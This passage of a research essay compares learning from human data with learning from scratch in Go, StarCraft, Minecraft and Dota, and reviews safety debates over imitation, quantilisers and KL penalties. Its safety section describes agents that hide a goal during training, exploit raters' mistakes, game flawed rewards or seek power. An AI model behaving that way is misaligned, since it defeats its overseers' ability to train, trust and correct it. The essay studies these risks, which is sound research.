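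No run in the paper changes only the starting policy. The researchers already had a human-trained 20-block network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, so they could have started self-play from it and compared the two learning curves. When someone in the Reddit session asked whether running AlphaGo Zero's algorithm from AlphaGo Lee's strategy would lead to the same final player or whether the old patterns would "spoil" something, Silver discussed ladders instead.

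The ratings rule out the strongest version of the ceiling argument, because Master began from human games and still became far better than any human player. Master was also rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, which had a human start too, so about three quarters of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to the larger AlphaGo Zero came while DeepMind was still using human data. If a human start imposes a ceiling in Go, the ceiling is well above human level, and on these figures it could explain at most the remaining 327 points.

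### Did human games leave Master with human habits?

A human start could still shape an agent's style without limiting it to human strength. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It also learned ladders only late in training, though they are among the first things human beginners learn.

Still, the larger AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, chose the same move as a professional 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the smaller and weaker version. This suggests that many of the moves professionals play are good ones, and that copying them would not harm an agent.

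Master doesn't seem to have been stuck in human habits either. In the Reddit session, one participant wrote that many moves in the self-play games DeepMind had released that spring "look almost alien to a human player". In the forum discussion *AlphaGo Zero*, a strong British amateur who posts as Uberdude studied 20 of the games between AlphaGo Zero and Master. One corner sequence appeared in eight of them but nowhere in a database of professional games. AlphaGo Zero always took the same side of the sequence and won seven of the eight games. It won about as often in the whole match, so the sequence may have given it no particular advantage. Master was willing to play the other side, which no professional in the database had done.

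Silver thinks human knowledge was a hindrance. He wrote on Reddit that before the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo sometimes evaluated a position incorrectly for many moves in a row. The team was tempted to add more Go knowledge, but eventually fixed the problem by using less and relying more on reinforcement learning. His account deserves weight because he saw the failed attempts. But it doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because "knowledge" here includes handcrafted rules as well as human games, and the team changed the algorithm at the same time.

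### Why Go suited learning from scratch

The researchers did give AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, which determine what moves are legal, what position each produces, and who has won. A computer can use those rules to simulate millions of games quickly and without error. At one minute per attempt, a robot arm would need over nine years to make 4.9 million attempts, and a simulated arm might learn movements that fail on a real one.

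Search during training also mattered. Silver wrote that DeepMind's early attempts to learn entirely from self-play were "quite unstable", and he credited search for the later stability. The early instability helps explain why the first AlphaGo began with human games. Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar algorithm, explained in the same discussion how search could stabilise training. Without search, a network may learn to exploit a weakness in its current opponent, which is a copy of itself, and only later learn to defend against the same attack. With search, the simulations that exploit the weakness also find the defence, before the network has learned to rely on that attack. Anthony's algorithm stayed stable when he removed several of AlphaGo Zero's other features, including the noise and the slowly changing store of past games.

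Self-play also gives the agent an opponent of equal strength at every stage, so it wins about half the time, whether it is a beginner or stronger than any human. By contrast, the StarCraft agents that Vinyals and colleagues trained from scratch never beat the easiest built-in opponent, so they had no wins to learn from.

Few other tasks offer all of this.

| Task | Score matches what designers want | Fast, exact simulator | Search through consequences | Equal opponent from self-play |
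|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, chess, shogi | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Hard | Yes |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Yes | Yes | Yes, with resets | No |
| Formal mathematical proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot opening a door | Mostly | Approximate | Limited | No |
| Giving advice to people | No | No | Limited | No |

Chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, share Go's advantages. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, taught itself all three games (DeepMind podcast *Go to Zero*, 2019). Search is harder in StarCraft because players can't see the whole map and have far more actions to choose from.

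An agent can sometimes manage without one of these advantages. OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2 learned from scratch through self-play without AlphaGo Zero's kind of search. According to Communications of the ACM, a later program in the AlphaGo line learned without being told the rules. But it still needed a game it could play over and over, with a clear result at the end.

### From games to the real world

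Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never moved from games to open-ended problems, where rewards are many and seem ill-defined. They write that human data offered "an appealing solution" because it contains examples of so many tasks. They want to keep that breadth while bringing back the ability to discover new knowledge.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, as an example of learning from experience, but AlphaProof first learned from around 100,000 proofs that people had written. It then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports the paper's claim that experience should supply most of the learning, but it isn't evidence for starting from random weights. Formal mathematics also has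 no opponent to make success possible at every level, so the exploration argument would predict that human examples help there.

Outside games and proofs, the harder problem may be the reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could turn a user's stated goal, such as getting fitter, into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later feedback would correct the network when it picked the wrong signals. This uses only a little human data, but it gives up the main advantage of Go, a reward that matches the true objective. A lower resting heart rate is only one sign of fitness, whether or not the agent starts from human demonstrations.

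Silver and Sutton now both have companies built on these ideas. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors value Silver's start-up at $5 billion and that it aims to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it rejects large language models as the way forward, and describes its planned agents as reinforcement learning "superlearners". Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Ineffable's valuation shows that investors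 take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence of how well an agent without human data would do where there is no exact simulator and no agreed way to keep score.

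## Does copying people make an agent safer? The two views

When nobody can specify an exact reward, an agent trained hard on an approximate one may increase it in ways its designers would never have accepted. Some researchers think imitating humans protects against this. People seldom do catastrophic things, so a good copy of a person should seldom do them either, and an agent that stays close to the copy should inherit some of that restraint. Other researchers think imitation can give an agent the wrong aims. The copy picks up cues and habits that accompanied success in the recordings of people, and reinforcement learning then strengthens them as long as they keep increasing the reward.

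### Imitation as protection

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced system, if trained only to imitate people, would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, and imitation training makes a system harder to tell apart from the people it copies. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a real extinction risk, because training makes those agents as competent as possible instead of as human as possible. Their claim is only about extinction, and a system trained to imitate reckless drivers will still drive recklessly.

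Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that a network trained to copy people might learn to plan in dangerous ways. People decide partly by planning, so a good imitator should end up containing something like a planner. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would". A network biased towards simple rules might therefore learn to plan without human limits, and the best way to achieve almost anything may include taking control of everyone's resources.

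Cohen and Hutter reply that the simpler, unlimited rule doesn't fit the data. However hard people in the recordings tried to finish a task, none of them took over the world to make sure of it, and a network clever enough to do so could surely tell the difference between the two rules. The network could still follow the human rule in most contexts and the unlimited one in a few, but that combination is more complicated than copying people throughout. Cohen and Hutter also answer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a system able to simulate a person's reasoning must itself be able to reason from ends to means. They point out that when a computer works out a person's plan in order to predict their next email, it doesn't carry out the plan.

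These replies depend on accurate imitation, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already pointed out that machines often can't do a task the way people do it. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, he considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such an agent is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it wouldn't attempt an elaborate scheme to seize power unless its user would.

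Suppose a person stacking blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The user wants the robot to stack them slowly, which no person in the recordings did. By several natural measures, the robot therefore matches the person most closely by failing every time. For example, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{person})$ is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks, but only $\ln(1/0.05)\approx 3$ if it always fails.

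Christiano's proposed fix, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to have the human adapt. A person and an AI each attempt the task, and a second AI guesses which attempt is whose. The first AI learns to pass for the person, while the person has to complete the task in a way that could pass for the AI, for instance by stacking slowly. Nothing in this game rewards effects on the outside world. The person would almost never take a catastrophic action, so taking one would also identify the AI. Training therefore discourages such actions as far as the second AI can recognise them. The method limits the AI's abilities, because the AI learns only what it and the person can both do in the same way. It doesn't learn to move, for example, if the person can only walk and it can only crawl.

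In *Imitation and justification*, Christiano adds that people could record their reasons along with their actions, so the evaluator could give a lower score to a complicated action that serves no purpose a person would state. He still expects imitating a person may sometimes be harder than solving the problem.

Even a perfect copy would also be only as safe as the person it copies. A participant in the forum discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. We have little evidence about what an ordinary person would do with great power, and a copy of that person would have no better evidence to learn from.

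### Quantilisers

While at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, a compromise between imitating people and maximising reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which Taylor presented at a workshop in 2016.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution $D$ over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and samples from those in proportion to $D$. At $q=1$ it imitates $D$, and as $q$ shrinks toward zero it approaches always choosing the action with the highest expected reward among those to which $D$ gives any probability.

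Throwing away the rest of the distribution makes each surviving action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so the quantiliser's probabilities satisfy $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm that an action does. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over the actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

An agent that samples from the best tenth of human behaviour therefore does at most 10 times as much expected harm as people do, and one that samples from the best hundredth does at most 100 times as much. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, because the bound holds for every $c$. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

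Suppose again that kart players ram each other in 1% of races, and that ramming is the surest way to win. A maximiser always rams. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ rams in 10% of races, and one with $q=0.01$ rams in every race. So the guarantee is useful only if the rate of harmful behaviour among people is much lower than $q$.

The quantiliser's guarantee also weakens over long tasks. If an agent quantilises each of 20 decisions separately with $q=0.1$, some sequences of actions could become $10^{20}$ times as likely as under $D$. The agent could instead rank and sample whole plans, which keeps the factor at ten but requires a trusted distribution over plans. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games and where everyday actions tend to be either extremely good or extremely bad.

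Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the robot was rewarded for leaning forward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Carey built quantilisers by ranking recorded human episodes according to the flawed reward and cloning only the best ones. They did better than the reinforcement learning agents on the true objective in all three tasks. However, they substantially outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping task, at $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two.

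Carey also worked out when the guarantee applies. The reward can badly overrate actions as long as the demonstrations are good enough on average, but there must be a limit on how far it underrates them. If it can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

The KL penalty, which designers use in practice to keep an agent close to its clone, is looser than a typical quantiliser. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal penalised policy can make an action up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the clone, or about 22,000 times at $\beta=0.1$. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that the penalty can become unreliable as a restraint when the reference policy is an idealised predictor of someone trustworthy.

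### Imitation as a source of wrong aims

According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), the hope behind many imitation schemes is that all the optimisation comes from people, whose conduct the designers can control. Hubinger separately asks whether training produces a network that really pursues the objective it was trained on, which he calls *inner alignment*. The second view starts from doubts that it does.

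Hubinger and four colleagues described the most alarming possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A network might acquire a long-term goal of its own and realise that it is in training. It would then behave as its designers wished so that training didn't change its goal, and pursue that goal once it was deployed. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this could happen to an imitator. They argue that the part of the network planning for the hidden goal would have only one useful job during training, which is to approve the output of the part that imitates people. They write that "a rock could do that", so training should gradually remove the planner and put its capacity to better use. They are less confident in this argument than in their others because it depends on the network's design. They also note that the examples in the 2019 paper concern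 reinforcement learning agents, which is a reason not to apply them to imitators. But an agent trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning does become a reinforcement learning agent, so their reply doesn't cover the second stage.

A more ordinary worry is that the clone learns the wrong goal without any deception. If the red banner hangs over every finish line in the recordings, a clone that follows the banner predicts the players' steering as well as one that follows the line, and the banner may be easier to see. If the clone learns to follow the banner, reinforcement learning starts with an agent that often wins that way, and each win strengthens the habit.

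Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent need not come to want reward. Reward reinforces the computations that led to it, which can be as narrow as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". An agent built from such computations may never represent the reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turn this into a method of prediction. They treat training as selection among *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations inside a network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. An agent might score perfectly because it wants reward, because it has a distant goal and scores well now to gain power later (which they call scheming), or because it has several narrower drives that together happen to score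 well. If these motives produce the same actions in training, training on reward won't favour one over another, and which one the agent ends up with depends on what they call the implicit prior. This includes whatever the network learned by imitation and any tendency of training to favour simple or fast computations.

The prior can also help. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that human imitation might make the intended motives more prominent, especially if the designers also describe those motives to the model. They think many current language models finish reinforcement learning without learning some cheats that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. This resembles the first view's account of inherited restraint. But they expect imitation to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

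Writers on this side disagree about which wrong aim to expect. Turner emphasises narrow, context-dependent habits. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 piece *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* argued that a capable model would learn how people score it and exploit their mistakes, because doing so scores higher than honesty wherever the raters err. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, gives more weight to goals that were only correlated with reward in training and that the agent then pursues in new settings, possibly by seeking power.

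Part of this disagreement is about how varied the training is. A copied habit works only on tasks like those in the recordings, while an agent that reasons about how it will score can use that reasoning on any task. *Physics of RL* (2026) shows this in a mathematical toy model. If reasoning about reward gives the agent an advantage on average, and carries over between tasks at least as well as narrow skills do, it can become dominant when there are more kinds of task, even if it starts out rarer. Mallen and Shlegeris make a similar argument but think that real training may use so few kinds of reward that a mix of separate drives is enough. They also raise the possibility that early events determine the outcome, because an agent that loses reward for a crude cheat may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. A 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection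 model*, adds that an AI's reflection on its own aims, which the model leaves out, might be the main influence.

### How long a copied habit lasts

Suppose the kart agent follows the banner in 95% of races and the finish line in 5%. In 99% of races, both lead to the same driving. In the other 1%, the banner hangs somewhere else, so an agent that heads for the line wins and gets a reward of 1, while one that heads for the banner gets 0. Averaged over all races, heading for the line therefore earns 0.01 more than heading for the banner.

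Let each update raise the log-odds of the goal, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.1 times this difference in average reward. (The KL formula gives exactly this rule if designers apply it with $\beta=10$ and reset the reference to the current policy after every update.) The log-odds start at $\ln(0.05/0.95)=-2.94$, and the two behaviours become equally common when the log-odds reach zero, which takes

$$\frac{2.94}{0.1\times 0.01}\approx 2{,}900 \text{ updates.}$$

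If the banner hangs over the finish line in every training race, the difference in reward is zero, so the agent still follows the banner in 95% of races no matter how long it trains.

This calculation assumes that the agent follows one rule for a whole race, that both rules win equally often when they agree, and that training measures the average difference without error. It also assumes that training changes only how often the agent follows each rule. A real network might learn the finish line better as it practises, or learn something else.

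The update rule also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) uses the plain policy gradient, which changes the agent's preference for an action according to how much better than average the action is and how often the agent takes it. The preference for a rarely tried goal therefore grows slowly at first. With the same step size of 0.1 and exact averages, parity takes about 12,400 updates.

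| Starting share of the habit | Races in which the two differ | Updates to parity, constant rule | Updates to parity, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 2,900 | 12,400 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 29,000 | 124,000 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 6,900 | 506,000 |
| 95% | None | Never | Never |

A much stronger habit only roughly doubles the wait under the constant rule, but multiplies it by about 40 under the policy gradient because the agent hardly ever tries the alternative.

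Training can strengthen a habit even when an alternative earns the same reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that mixes several fixed policies and learns only how often to use each. They prove that the agent's use of any policy that earns less than the best available reward eventually falls towards zero. Among the policies that tie for best, the one used most often at the start keeps increasing its lead, provided that some other policy does worse.

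Suppose the kart agent follows the banner in 57% of races, heads for the finish line in 3%, and drives aimlessly in 40%. Suppose also that the first two always win and aimless driving always loses. Following the banner starts out 19 times as common as heading for the finish line. By the time the policy gradient has cut aimless driving to 1%, it is about 147 times as common, and the share of races in which the agent heads for the finish line has dropped from 3% to 0.7%. The agent now wins 99% of races, up from 60%, but is less likely to be aiming for the finish line. Geodesic cautions that such toy models don't prove that large language models behave this way.

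The first view relies on a KL penalty toward the clone for restraint, but the penalty also preserves the habit. For the agent that starts at 95% and 5%, with the clone as a fixed reference and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy follows the finish line in only 5.5% of races, however long training lasts. To raise that to 50%, the designers would have to lower $\beta$ to about 0.0034, which would also remove most of the restraint on actions such as ramming.

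### Where the predictions differ

If imitating people makes an agent safer, a heavier penalty or a shorter run of reinforcement learning should help, since both keep the agent closer to human behaviour. If copied habits are the danger and the reward is accurate, a lighter penalty and longer training should help, as long as some training tasks require the agent to break the habit to reach the goal. An experiment could find both effects in the same agent. With a heavy penalty, the kart agent might ram less but drive to the wrong place more often on new tracks.

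The views also differ about actions that earn high reward but that people rarely take. Cohen and Hutter's argument implies that a clone will avoid them, and a quantiliser limits how much more common they can become. On the second view, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning will eventually favour these actions once it has tried them. In Geodesic's model, an honest method solves 80% of tasks and a cheat always earns the reward. If the cheat starts out rare, the agent learns the honest method first but switches to the cheat with enough further training, so an experiment that stopped before the switch would appear to support the first view.

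To find out whether imitation causes a wrong aim, researchers would need to compare a clone with an agent trained from scratch on the same reward. That agent might also learn to follow the red banner, since the banner is in the game either way. If the second view is right, the clone will follow misplaced banners more often, and including some misplaced banners in the recordings will reduce the problem even if the reward stays the same. If the first view is right, the agent trained from scratch will more often do things no person would do.

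More varied reinforcement learning could weaken both human restraint and copied habits. *Physics of RL* predicts that reasoning about reward will then take over, so the agent's behavior should change with its beliefs about what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found this pattern for honesty late in one of OpenAI's training runs. An agent still following a copied habit should behave the same way whatever it believes about reward.

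## What human data added in StarCraft and Minecraft

In a large enough game, an agent that starts from random weights may never learn to play, so nobody can tell what goal it would have pursued. StarCraft II and Minecraft are good tests of whether human data solves this exploration problem, because the researchers who built the best-known agents for these games also trained versions with less human data or none.

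### Human games in StarCraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II agent, can give an order to any subset of its units. That makes about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives an example of why trial and error fails here. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units might do even better with aircraft. But if it builds a few and flies them clumsily, it loses more games than before, so training pushes it back to ground units. The agent gets plenty of reward, unlike in Montezuma's Revenge, but it can't reach the better strategy through small changes that each improve its results.

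AlphaStar therefore began with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the human ranking. The researchers trained one network for each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings, to predict the player's next action. Each network also received a summary of the player's strategy, called $z$. This lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, in order, and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. This input lets one network reproduce many distinct human strategies. The researchers left $z$ blank in a tenth of cases so that the networks also learned to play without it. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. Before any reinforcement learning, these networks ranked above 84% of human players on the official online ladder.

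The reward in the next stage was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because an agent that only plays its latest self can cycle through strategies that each beat the last, as in rock-paper-scissors, DeepMind trained a *league* of agents. The main agents played against themselves and against saved copies of all the league's players, with more games against those that were hard to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Every agent started from a clone, and DeepMind sometimes reset the exploiters to the clone's weights so that they would look for new weaknesses. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

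A KL penalty also kept the agents close to the clone of human play, and the main agents sometimes received an extra reward for following a $z$ taken from a human game.

### What each use of the human games added

Vinyals and colleagues measured these contributions by training simplified agents with different amounts of human data.

| Training | Test Elo | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
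| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | |
| Imitation only | 936 | +787 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone's weights | 1,020 | +84 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 | +380 |
| The same, plus $z$ | 1,540 | +140 |

On this scale, a player that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418. So the agent trained without human data was much weaker than the Very Easy opponent, which fits the failures of the 2017 agents trained from scratch.

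The clone's weights made a very large difference, but almost all of it was present before reinforcement learning began. Training from those weights without any further human influence added only 84 points. The full method added 604 points to the clone's rating, 520 of them from keeping the agent close to human play during training. The paper gives two formulas for converting rating gaps into win rates and treats them as roughly equal. By those formulas, a player with an 84-point lead wins 55% to 58% of games, and one with a 380-point lead, the amount the KL penalty added, wins 72% to 83%.

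DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), suggests why. The clone can already carry out many strategies, but some are easier to improve than others. Plain reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones, and the rest then look worse and worse because the agent has stopped practising them. The KL penalty keeps them in use long enough to improve.

The experiment has several limits. All the games were played on one map, with the same race on both sides, and the agents trained without exploiters. Each run lasted $10^{10}$ steps, about 5% of the main run if the main run kept up its stated 50,000 steps per second for 44 days. An agent without the KL penalty might have caught up with more training. A full league also gets variety from exploiters, and adding them raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The researchers added the components in only one order, so the 380 points measure what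 the penalty adds to an agent that already starts from the clone and doesn't yet use $z$.

The choice of test opponents also favoured agents trained with human data. The opponents came from the full league or had trained on hand-picked human strategies, such as early flying units, which an agent without human data might never have faced. The tests may therefore exaggerate the weakness of the agent trained from scratch. But that agent was clearly poor, because the Very Easy opponent scored higher on the same scale.

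### A reward for playing a human opening

DeepMind calculated the extra reward by comparing what the agent built with the $z$ from the human game. For the opening, it measured the *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. For the rest, it counted the entries that differed between the two summaries. Each part of this reward was active a quarter of the time.

This reward differs from the true objective, because an agent can follow a human opening faithfully and still lose. The researchers accepted the mismatch during training so that the agent would practise openings it would otherwise drop. To limit the effect, they also trained the agents without any $z$, which left them free to choose their own strategy. The agents that played on the human ladder used this unconditional mode.

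The final agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, above 99.8% of ranked human players, while the clones had averaged 3,699. The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each race anonymously, so we can't tell from the ratings how it would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

Although AlphaStar's training kept it close to human play, the professional player Diego Schwimer called its play "unimaginably unusual". However, its interface let it select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and it didn't seem to use this ability in practice. Vinyals and colleagues attribute that to its human starting point. If they are right, this is a small example of a restraint learned from humans surviving 44 days of training to win, though they didn't check whether an agent with less human data would have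 used the ability.

### From web videos to a diamond pickaxe

In Minecraft, players gather materials from a world made of blocks and craft tools that let them gather better ones. They start with wood, which they use to make a wooden pickaxe, and progress to stone, iron and eventually diamond. People have posted an enormous number of videos of the game, but the videos don't record which keys the player pressed, and behavioural cloning needs those actions.

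Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to infer players' actions from video. OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If the view swings left in the following frame, the player moved the mouse left, whatever the reason. The network identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings would have been nearly enough. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a clone on the labelled video.

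The clone could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues then trained a copy of the clone further on videos of people starting new worlds. They called this copy the *early-game model*, and it made two and a half times as many crafting tables as the original clone.

The agent was trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, though proficient players usually need more than twenty. It received rewards for items along the way, from an eighth of a point for a log to eight points for the pickaxe. Even the first reward is hard to find by chance. An agent already facing a tree must choose to attack 60 times in a row to collect one log. If it attacks with probability one half at each step, it succeeds about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

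| Start of reinforcement learning | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost no reward; never reliably collects logs |
| Clone of all the videos | Yes | Mines iron ore and makes furnaces, but never smelts iron |
| Early-game model | Yes | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Early-game model | No | Stalls after 100,000 episodes with logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

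Human players with the same goal obtained an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, diamonds in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The best agent obtained iron pickaxes and diamonds more often than people did, but diamond pickaxes much less often.

The general clone's failure shows why coverage matters. Its training videos included people smelting iron in furnaces, but Baker and colleagues think the clone did this so rarely, even with the right materials, that reinforcement learning could not find it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that players in the early-game videos consistently make crafting tables and simple tools, so a clone trained on those videos tries these steps more often.

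But the clone that crafts best isn't necessarily the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues also trained a version on recordings of paid players building houses. It made 213 times as many crafting tables as the general clone, and it made stone tools, which the early-game model did not. In a preliminary comparison with somewhat different rewards, reinforcement learning from the house-building model went better at first, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game model had overtaken it.

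### Keeping the agent near the clone in Minecraft

The early-game agent without a KL penalty learned to obtain only the four items its starting policy could already obtain. Baker and colleagues think it lost the skills for later items while practising the earlier ones, before the later skills had earned any reward.

The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the researchers also had to change the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At the usual rate, the agent without the penalty didn't even learn to collect logs, so they tried five rates and kept the best, which was about a seventh as large. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore be that it makes large updates safe. But the unpenalised agent still stalled at the best of the five rates, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

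Their penalty also reverses the order of the two policies in the KL divergence, from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. The penalty then becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to an action the clone might take, which makes it well suited to preserving unrewarded skills.

The researchers found that too strong a penalty stopped the agent from pursuing the reward, while too weak a penalty didn't protect its skills. They therefore started with a coefficient of 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 0.027. The agent had to stay near human play while it was learning the early items and could move further away later. This suggests that designers can partly avoid the ceiling that human data may impose by using the clone to guide exploration and then gradually weakening the penalty.

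### Doing without demonstrations

OpenAI had already shown with OpenAI Five that an agent can learn a long, complicated game through self-play, without human demonstrations. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 20,000 steps, and the agent chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

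The team instead built human knowledge into OpenAI Five's reward. The agent earned points for gaining gold and experience, staying healthy and destroying towers, and lost points for standing in the wrong part of the map. The team chose these rewards based on its own familiarity with the game and what players generally agree is good.

The designers also made the game smaller. They used 17 of its 117 heroes and supplied the agent with numerical descriptions of the game instead of images. Hand-written rules decided which items to buy and which abilities to improve. Berner and colleagues point out that AlphaStar handled similar decisions, such as what to build, with statistics from human games. The two teams thus dealt with a similar problem in different ways, one with rules and the other with recordings. (OpenAI Five did use a little human data: to vary the purchases during training, the rules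 sometimes added items that people often buy for that hero.)

The hand-written rules may have helped OpenAI Five avoid some of the trouble that aircraft cause in StarCraft. When the team let the agent control a new action, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use it, and so never found the few situations where it helped.

A smaller experiment tested how much the detailed rewards mattered. An agent rewarded only for the final result reached 155 on TrueSkill, a scale on which random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8 points means winning 80% of games. A hand-written program scored about 100, and the version that beat the champions scored 254. So the agent could learn to play reasonably well from wins and losses alone, though much more slowly. The simplified AlphaStar agent without human data was also trained on wins and losses and made almost no progress, but it had no hand-written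 rules to choose its buildings, and the games differ in many other ways.

OpenAI Five also needed a great deal of computing. Its training took ten months and used the equivalent of a quadrillion operations per second for 770 days, much of it to adapt the agent as the game and the code changed. A second agent, trained from scratch after those changes were finished, needed about a fifth as much computing and won over 98% of its games against the original. The original had levelled off below what a fresh agent could reach, which is weak evidence that inherited weights can limit an agent in general. However, those weights came from the agent's own earlier training, not from human data.

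Like AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five developed some human habits, such as concentrating resources on its strongest heroes, without imitating human players. Human-looking behaviour in a trained agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned it from demonstrations, especially when the designers' reward reflects human ideas of good play.

### Diamonds from random weights

Minecraft also provides a counterexample: in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called DreamerV3 without human data. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the game will respond to the agent's actions, and improves its policy on imagined sequences from that model. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. Each used one graphics processor for nine days. OpenAI's clone took nine days on 720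 graphics processors, and the reinforcement learning afterwards took six days on 80 graphics processors and tens of thousands of ordinary processors.

But DreamerV3 had an easier version of the task. It could craft an item with a single command, while OpenAI's agent had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. It also received a list of the items it was carrying. Hafner and colleagues also changed how blocks break, because an agent that picks actions at random rarely holds down a key for long. Its episodes lasted up to 30 minutes instead of ten.

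The measures of success differ too. "Every agent found a diamond" means that each agent found at least one during training, whereas OpenAI's agent found diamonds in almost a fifth of its episodes.

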